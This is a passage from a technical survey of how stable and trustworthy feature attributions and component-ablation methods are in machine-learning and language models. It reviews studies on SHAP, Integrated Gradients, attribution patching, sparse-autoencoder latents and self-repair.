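Both measures grow tenfold if we multiply every score by ten. Measures based on rank do not change. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two lists have in common. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two lists put all features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

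Suppose the scores of three features change from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01). The distance between the lists is only 0.014, but the top-1 overlap is 0 and the rank correlation is 0.5. The top-2 overlap is 1, so someone who wanted to know which two features matter would get the same answer.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed early on that slight changes to an image can substantially alter its attribution without changing the prediction. This can happen with gradients because a function's slope can change a lot while its output barely changes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

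Methods that remove features are less exposed to this problem because they use the model's outputs and not its slopes. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a limit on their instability in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Suppose the model's output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance. For occlusion and for Shapley values with a fixed baseline or marginal replacement,

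$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le 2L\sqrt{d}\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Each score is a difference between predictions with and without a feature, or an average of such differences. Each prediction can change by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, so the score can change by at most twice that. Combining $d$ scores into one distance adds the factor $\sqrt d$. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the bound is $56L$ times the change in the input, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case limits are often far too loose.

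Conditional replacement has a weaker guarantee because, when two features are near-copies, a small change in one shifts the plausible values of the other, which adds to the change in the scores.

Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine data and handwritten digits with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make a network's output change more gradually. The more weight decay they used, the less the Shapley values changed when they altered the inputs. Unstable scores can therefore come from the model rather than the attribution method.

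### Changes that the scores should reflect

The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ changes abruptly where the two inputs tie. At (1.001, 1), only the first input affects the output, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 1.001), it is (0, 1). The output is 1.001 and the gradient is correct at both points, but the gradient's local Lipschitz estimate is at least 1,000.

Smoothing would make the scores much more stable. The table compares the plain gradient with the gradient averaged over normally distributed noise, which is added to each input with a standard deviation of 0.1. Infidelity is the squared gap between predicted and actual changes in output, averaged over three equally likely tests at (1.001, 1). The tests lower the first input, the second input or both by 0.1.

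| | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at (1.001, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.503, 0.497 |
| Scores at (1, 1.001) | 0, 1 | 0.497, 0.503 |
| Change in scores ÷ change in input | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Infidelity | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Smoothing improves both measures here. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that smoothing can lower sensitivity without worsening infidelity, under certain conditions. But the result depends on how much the test changes the input. If we lower the first input by only 0.0005, the plain gradient predicts the drop in output exactly, while the smoothed gradient predicts about half of it.

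Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests compare inputs that look alike to people but that the model treats differently, in which case different explanations are reasonable. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

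They therefore compare an image only with similar images that have the same predicted class and a similar raw score for that class. To produce these similar images, they train a separate image generator for each original image. They then average the distances between the attributions and call this measure output similarity-based robustness (OSR).

Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. On the photographs, the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients as the least robust method for the good network and the fourth most robust for the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, and they take this as evidence that it tests the methods and not the network. But OSR uses distances between scores, so a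 method that always produces larger scores could rank low for both networks for that reason alone.

A model can give similar outputs for two inputs while depending on different features. The two inputs to the max function have identical outputs, so OSR would still penalise the correct change in the gradient.

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar SHAP values are across all texts with the same label. But two film reviews can be positive for different reasons, one praising the acting and the other the music, so correct explanations of them should differ.

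Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by faithfulness correlation, replacing features with baseline values, which may favour methods such as Integrated Gradients. The finding is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' result that smoothing can preserve faithfulness, since they did not claim that it always does.

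### Retraining and equally accurate models

Training the same kind of model again can reverse the order in which SHAP ranks two features. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast-cancer dataset, changing the random seed and the split between training and test data each time. Two of the features, the worst perimeter and worst area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. SHAP ranked them in opposite orders in 48% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected by chance.

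Correlation alone was not enough to cause this. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed in only 2% of pairs, because one is clearly more important than the other. Suppose the difference between two features' scores varies normally across models, with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a newly trained model reverses the usual order is then

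$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the typical difference equals the standard deviation, the probability is 16%.

Part of the instability came from changing the data split. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the seed, 23% of feature pairs were unstable, meaning their order reversed more than 10% of the time. With changing splits, 37% were unstable.

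Their models were boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it uses up much of the signal they share, leaving less for the other. In an idealised calculation, the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but it was only 1.9 in simulations with trees of depth 6.

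Averaging scores over several models reduces reversals but may take many models. Averaging over 25 models cut reversals to below 1% on simulated data, but on the breast-cancer data the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" still changed places 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues reported no reversals for averages of 50 models, but this means little because they had only 50 models to draw from.

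Fisher, Rudin and Dominici approach the same problem without retraining. Their model class reliance is the range of importance that a feature can have among all models in a class whose loss is close to that of a reference model. If $\mathrm{MR}_j(f)$ is the loss after shuffling feature $j$ divided by the loss before, the range is

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal R}\mathrm{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R}\mathrm{MR}_j(f)\Big], \qquad \mathcal R = \{f\in\mathcal F : R(f)\le R(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\},$$

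where $R(f)$ is the expected loss and $\epsilon$ is the extra loss we are willing to accept.

In the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, suppose the target also contains noise with variance 1. A model that puts weight $w$ on $x_1$ and $1-w$ on the copy has a loss of 1, and shuffling $x_1$ raises it to $1+2w^2$. For weights between 0 and 1, the range runs from 1 (no reliance) to 3. If the lower end of a feature's range is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on that feature.

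Scores can also differ between models that make the same predictions on real data, as they did for models A and B in that example. Lin and colleagues prove that conditional replacement prevents this for the removal-based methods they study.

### Agreement between language models

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether attributions for one language model apply to another. This matters to anyone who studies an open model hoping to understand a closed one. They used 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

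For each pair of models, $r^2$ is the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear fit to the other model's values explains. The median was 0.718 for the predictions, but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. For comparison, shuffling the sentence scores gave 0.175, and repeated measurements of the same models gave at least 0.913.

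Part of the gap between predictions and attributions comes from easy agreement about which answers are correct. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those whose correct answer is "false", they were 0.407 and 0.429.

Agreement was higher when one sentence clearly supported the answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was correct 82% of the time. Random choice would be correct 29% of the time, and choosing by word overlap was correct 63% of the time. In the remaining prompts, Qwen's prediction was correct 47% of the time.

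When the attributions for two models differ, both can be correct, because each describes a different model. We therefore cannot assume that an explanation of one model applies to another just because the models give the same answers.

### Sampling noise, baselines and feature encoding

Some methods give different scores each time they run, even with the same model and input, because they use random samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how much of a ranking survives this noise. They run a method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions for two features, their separability is

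$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(t),q(t))\,dt}{\int \max(p(t),q(t))\,dt}.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.81. An attribution is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold.

Conti and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and DiCE on 50 rows from each of four datasets. DiCE is based on alternative inputs that change the prediction. With a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on every row of two datasets, and on 74% and 96% of rows in the other two. DiCE was often about as stable as random scores.

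More samples can reduce this kind of noise, but they cannot correct a misleading score. A method with no randomness gets a separability of 1 even when two features score 0.500 and 0.501, and retraining the model could easily reverse their order.

Taking more samples cannot remove the effect of the baseline either. Changing the baseline can shift all the credit to one feature, as in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$, so a reported attribution is incomplete unless it includes the baseline.

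The way the data represent a feature can also change its score. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age had the highest SHAP score. They then divided age into 12 equal intervals and replaced each person's age with the median for their interval. Age fell to fifth place, although the model was the same.

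When the model was also retrained on the grouped ages, age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking for some people. This shift may be correct, since a model that sees only broad age groups has less information about age.

Hwang and colleagues also show how a company could hide its use of age from an auditor. The company keeps its model but searches for age intervals that push age down the SHAP ranking. In their experiments, at least 88% of the resulting explanations still added up to the model's original decision. Similarly, in a model of public health insurance coverage, combining Black and White people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

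In these attacks, SHAP explains predictions for altered inputs. An auditor should therefore check that the inputs SHAP explains match the ones the model uses to make decisions.

### Randomising the model

A model's attributions should change if a researcher destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the attribution maps before and after.

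Randomizing the weights substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop's maps did not change substantially, even when all the weights were random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. After randomisation, its maps still looked similar to the originals, and the rank correlation between the scores' magnitudes stayed high. When the researchers kept the scores' signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The factor $x_j-x'_j$ in the method's formula helps to explain why the maps still looked similar. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of a bright digit on a black background remains visible.

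In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Integrated Gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the object's shape, and a person judging by eye could mistake them for sensible explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether the test is fair to the methods that fail it. If an image contains only one object, maps for very different models may all highlight it. The researchers therefore built images with several objects and trained one network to recognise a digit and another to recognise a shape. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for trained networks looked different from those for a random network. Both methods therefore passed, so the modified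 test gives no reason to prefer either.

The paper still accepts that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. Removal-based methods meet this requirement more directly because they calculate their scores from the model's outputs. As Lin and colleagues randomised the weights in their tests on the wine data, removal-based scores diverged from their original values faster than Integrated Gradients scores did.

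However, passing the test is weak evidence. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its scores would change completely whenever the weights did.

### Stable but uninformative scores

A method that gives every feature a score of 0 is perfectly stable and tells us nothing. This is a problem for any attempt to measure quality by stability alone, including the Explanation Reliability Index that Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. They start from four axioms:

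- Small random changes to the input should barely change the scores.
- Merging two redundant features should leave the explanation consistent.
- Small updates to the model should produce small changes in the scores.
- Slight shifts in the data distribution should have little effect on the average scores.

For each kind of change, they calculate the average distance $\Delta$ between the scores before and after, and convert it to an index:

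$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

A further version measures how much the scores change from one time step to the next.

The axiom about redundancy can penalise correct scores. Suppose a model predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and both equal 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. If we merge the copy into $x_1$, the model becomes $x_1$ and the score for $x_1$ becomes 1. Both scores are correct for their models, but the index counts the difference as instability.

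Sengupta and colleagues tested the index on recordings of brain activity, motion-sensor data, electricity demand and small photographs. With noise added to the input, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 on the photographs but about 0.50 on the brain recordings.

Some of their results are hard to interpret. On the brain recordings, random scores changed less over time than SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores did. Their own method gets a perfect result by construction, and they report one negative distance for SHAP, which the definition does not allow.

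Sengupta and colleagues also compared stability with usefulness. Constant scores got a perfect 1 for stability over time, but the features selected with them explained none of the variation in the target. The gradient multiplied by the input scored only 0.21 for stability, yet the features it ranked highest explained 87%. They therefore describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining the index with a test of usefulness.

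Attention weights in language models are a less artificial case. They control how much the model draws on each token when it processes another. Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention was very similar across the open models (median $r^2$ of 0.904), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in how deleting sentences affected another model (median $r^2$ of 0.002).

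## Ablating the internal components of language models

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from the residual stream at earlier tokens to the current one. MLP layers, which are made of many simple units called neurons, process each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the final total. Heads and neurons are internal components, and the values they produce are their activations.

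A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is called a latent, and a latent fires on a token if the sum for that token includes it. Researchers often call latents "features", but latents are internal components, not inputs to the model.

To ablate a component, researchers replace its activation, usually in one of three ways:

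- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another, randomly chosen prompt.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a matched prompt. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A researcher can run the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version with the names swapped, copy one head's activation from the clean run to the corrupted one, and measure how far the output recovers:

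$$\text{restored share} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat y_{\text{clean}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

This task, indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test case.

Patching and ablation can disagree about which components matter. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a related network that makes predictions from tables. On one task, patching each of three heads at its best layer restored between 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. Ablating one head changed the output by 0.076, but ablating either of the others changed it by only about 0.015. A head's clean activation can carry enough information to repair a corrupted run even if the intact model barely depends on that head.

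### How the replacement value changes the result

In each row of this table, a component $a$ takes two values equally often, and the rest of the model computes a simple function of it. The last four columns show the average squared change in the output under each replacement.

| Values of $a$ | Output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 11 | $a - 10$ | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
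| −1 or 1 | $a^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, zero ablation has a large effect because the rest of the model relies on $a$ being near 10. In the second row, the model's output is always 1, so the component carries no useful information. Zero and mean ablation still change the output because they give the component a value it never takes.

If the original output is also the correct answer, the last column is the optimal ablation that Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which replaces a component with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. Optimal ablation can never make a component look more important than zero or mean ablation does, since those also replace it with a constant.

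Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false version of it. If a component's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on the other, with midpoint $m$, replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the other statement. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond a full swap, and a dose of 2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal that ablation was supposed to remove.

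### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Patching every component on every prompt takes a separate run of the model each time. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. If an intervention adds $\delta$ to an activation $a$, and $F$ is the output, then

$$F(a + \delta) - F(a) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla F(a).$$

The estimate is the change in the activation times the gradient of the output. It is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. The table shows three ways this can happen.

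| Failure | Function | Edit | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | $1/(1+e^{-a})$ | 8 to −8 | −0.005 | −0.999 |
| Cancellation | $a - \min(a, 1)$ | 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Large edit | $a^2$ | 1 to 4 | 6 | 15 |

In the first row, the function is nearly flat at the starting point, as attention can be when a head gives almost all its weight to one token. In the second, the component affects the output through two routes that cancel at first, until one reaches its limit. In the third, the slope changes as the component is edited, so the error grows with the size of the edit.

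Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching for attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects. The results ran from 7% to 69%. Even within one model, Gemma-2-2B, the error was 7% on a task about comparing years and 52% on recalling facts.

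These errors can change which components look important. In GPT-2, a small early language model, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one head more than fourfold. That head, which is known to take part in IOI, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang write the error as

$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) - \delta\cdot\nabla F(a) = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

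where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. In the example of $a^2$, this term is 9, which is exactly the missing amount. They found that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network and not from the component itself. A correction based only on the component's own curvature made the estimates much worse.

Adding the full second-order term usually reduced the error. On IOI in GPT-2, it lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the edit into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. With Pythia-410M, however, the edits were so large that a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps lowered it only to 18%.

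The error on factual recall in Pythia-410M stayed above 63% even with ten steps of Integrated Gradients along the path of the edit. With enough steps, that method should give the exact effect of patching one component, so either the output changes sharply over a small part of the path or the two measurements differ in some other way.

Averaging over many prompts does not necessarily remove the errors in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that each component's error tended to go in the same direction across prompts. They therefore measured some effects exactly on earlier prompts and used the errors they found to correct later averages. On factual recall, the correction cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. On IOI in one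 model, it raised the error by 52%, probably because they had measured mainly components with large estimates, whose errors were not typical.

### Choosing latents by their scores

Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by checking which ones activate when it occurs. They then ablate these latents, or steer the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether scores based on these activations predict the effects of the interventions.

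In one example, the model Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A version of Du and colleagues' disentangled importance selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Zeroing the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353, although it changed the activations four times as much as zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent did. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient predicted both effects closely.

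Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. They chose it from cases where latents selected by gradient had a larger effect than those selected by importance score, so it does not show how common such cases are.

The main experiments covered four models and eleven tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and indirect object identification (IOI). Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with a linear probe. The probe is a regression that predicts the model's output from how strongly a latent's direction is present at the final token. The table shows how well each method predicted the effect of zeroing single latents on held-out prompts.

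| Model | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Correlation: gradient | Correlation: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe does worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. The probe predicts no change whenever a latent does not fire at the final token, even if zeroing it at earlier tokens affects the answer. Probes that averaged over all token positions avoided most of these zeros, but their predictions still differed in sign from the gradient's for an average of 16% to 54% of latents across tasks, depending on the model.

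The gradient's success is less surprising because the gradient approximates the intervention that the test carries out. Its correlations of about 0.6 on the Gemma models show that it predicted the direction of an effect more reliably than the size.

The gradient was also better at choosing which latents to steer. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each score ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first. For small edits, the gradient did so in all 28, the importance score in 4 and the probe in 2. Random guessing would do so in about 3. The gradient's count fell to 16 when the edit was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, and to 5 when it was five times that size.

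They also ablated groups of up to ten latents. Groups chosen by gradient had larger effects than groups chosen by correlation or by the probe in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than groups chosen by the importance score in 23 of the 28, but that advantage could be due to chance differences between tasks.

An ablation result also applies only to the computation that receives the altered value. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict from latents whether an AI agent needs to use a tool, then set some of the probes' input latents to zero. They caution that this shows which latents the probe depends on, but not which ones control the agent's decision.

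### Why observation cannot settle the effect of an intervention

Functions that agree on all the data can respond differently to an intervention, as in the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy. If two activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every prompt, no correlation, statistical test or probe can show whether the output is $h_1$ or $h_2$, but adding 1 to $h_1$ alone changes the output only if the output is $h_1$.

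Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $\Delta(H)$ the edit that an intervention makes. They define the effect to be predicted as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big],$$

the average of edit times gradient. If the average edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data are compatible with any value of $\alpha$, positive or negative. The proof adds a term to $F$ that is zero on all the data but has a slope in the new direction. It therefore assumes that we cannot rule out such functions in advance.

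In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven, so the activations within each group varied in at most ten directions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more directions, so observation might still identify the effect. Anyone with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

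The gap between the probe's prediction $\rho$ and $\alpha$ has three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}.$$

- The Stein residual arises when the output curves as the activation changes. Suppose $h$ is 0 or 1 equally often and the output is $3h^2 - 2h^3$. A line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 0 at both.
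- The omitted-variable term arises when the intervention changes something different from what usually changes along with the probe's input. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal and the output is $h_2$, a probe on $h_1$ has a slope of 1, but editing $h_1$ alone does nothing. This term also covers edits at tokens that the probe does not read.
- The edit-gradient covariance arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on one prompt in ten, and each unit adds 2 to the output on those prompts and nothing on the others. Zeroing the latent lowers the output by 2 on average. Multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average gradient of 0.2 predicts a fall of only 0.2.

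For steering, the first two parts were each typically at least about half as large as the probe's coefficient, while the gradient-based effect was typically 3% to 5% of that coefficient. The covariance is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt. For ablation, the covariance contributed more than the product of averages for 52% of the selected latents in GPT-2 and 17% in Llama.

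### Integrated Gradients on learned edits

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on the effects of a hint. They asked two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whether the person who wrote an online post had behaved wrongly. The hint, included in half of the prompts, was a statement that the user thought the poster was in the wrong.

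The researchers kept each written response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the hint. They then trained a small network to edit the residual stream at a middle layer so that the probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. They used Integrated Gradients, with no edits as the baseline, to divide the improvement in this match among the edits at individual tokens.

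To check the scores, Im and colleagues removed one edit at a time and reran the later layers. For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The table shows the median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it.

| Predictor | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |

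Integrated Gradients therefore added information beyond the size of the edit, though not much for DeepSeek. Relevance patching, a faster method that changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network, reached only 0.18 and 0.16.

Choosing half of the positions for their high scores probably raised these correlations, because it guaranteed a wide spread of scores. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten example responses, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most tokens have such low scores that noise determines their order. The scores may be useful for finding a few important edits but not for ranking the rest.

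Many of the highest scores fell on spaces, line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question. To test whether these tokens matter in the original model, without the learned edits, the researchers patched its activations at those tokens. This reproduced several times more of the hint's effect on the next-token probabilities than patching the same number of random tokens did, but still only 16% of the effect in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek.

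### When other components compensate

A component can score highly but have little effect when removed, because other components make up for its loss. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. They scored each attention head by how much it contributed to the residual stream and how strongly it pushed towards either answer. Removing the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks lowered F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only 0.014 from about 0.91. The classifier missed 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000 but raised 50 fewer false alarms. Removing the six heads that scored highest on correctly accepted harmless prompts lowered F1 by 0.009.

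Bouger and colleagues suggest the network is redundant but have not yet tested this. The scores may also overstate the importance of these heads. A comparison with six randomly chosen heads would show whether this small loss is unusual.

The evidence of compensation is better in IOI. Three heads in GPT-2 normally write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

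Researchers call this self-repair, and it also occurs on tasks other than IOI. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to compensate.

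In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared the effect of ablating a head with its direct contribution to the output. If a head directly adds 1 to a token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.6, the rest of the network has repaired 0.4. They found partial repair for many heads, including some in the last layer. Normalisation accounts for part of this repair, because removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains.

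Other self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the removed one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in IOI to two heads that usually push against the predicted name. These two heads suppress the name less when the heads that promote it are removed.

Scores computed on the intact model can be zero for a backup component. Suppose a primary component outputs $p = 1$, a backup outputs $b = \max(0, 1-p)$, and the model's output is $p + b$. The backup outputs 0 while the primary works, so zeroing it changes nothing and its activation times gradient is 0. An unused component that always outputs 0 would get the same scores. Setting $p$ to 0 raises $b$ to 1, so the model's output stays at 1 and falls to 0 only if both components are removed.

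Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of ablating a component grows once the primary components are removed. On IOI, their method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The method has an advantage in this test because researchers had found these backups by removing the primary heads. But the figure fell to 40% when other sets of three heads were removed with similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

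Ahmad and colleagues argue that backups do not switch on at all. They changed the dose $\lambda$ to the one or two neurons that matter most for judging statements true or false, and measured the contribution of later components to the correct answer. Within the normal range of activations, it followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the main neurons carry no signal, and $\gamma$ is its response to that signal. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma$, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues think these components already oppose the signal before ablation, and that ablation removes this opposition.

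This account is compatible with backups that look inactive. For example, if "own" is 2 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is removed. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose directions promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for components in general.

Redundancy also complicates the search for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 that performed IOI almost equally well. In the version trained to resist small disturbances to its inputs, 276 latents accounted for 90% of the attribution, compared with 343 in the other. The table shows how many connections it took in each version to reproduce a given share of the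 behaviour.

| Share reproduced | Standard model | Disturbance-resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with more concentrated attribution needed the smaller circuit only for the stricter targets. Elimadi used a gradient-based score to choose the connections, so a model could also appear to need a large circuit because the score ranks its connections badly.

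## Attributions in applied models and in the hands of users

Researchers in medical imaging often judge an attribution map by whether it highlights the part of the body a doctor would examine. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, tested whether models depend on the part their maps highlight. They used two neural networks, VideoMAE and R(2+1)D, that take ultrasound videos and estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat.

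Han and Kim measured how much of each map's highlighted region fell inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle. They scored random maps in the same way to find the overlap expected by chance. VideoMAE's maps overlapped the ventricle 3.55 times as much as chance, and R(2+1)D's maps overlapped it 4.20 times as much. R(2+1)D's ratio is only 18% higher, which suggests that the two networks rely on the ventricle to a similar degree.

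### Replacing the ventricle

To measure that reliance, Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in every frame with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. This destroyed the ventricle's structure but kept the brightness realistic. As a control, they replaced an equal area outside both the ventricle and the highlighted region. Replacing the ventricle changed VideoMAE's prediction twice as much as replacing the control area did, and it changed R(2+1)D's prediction six times as much.

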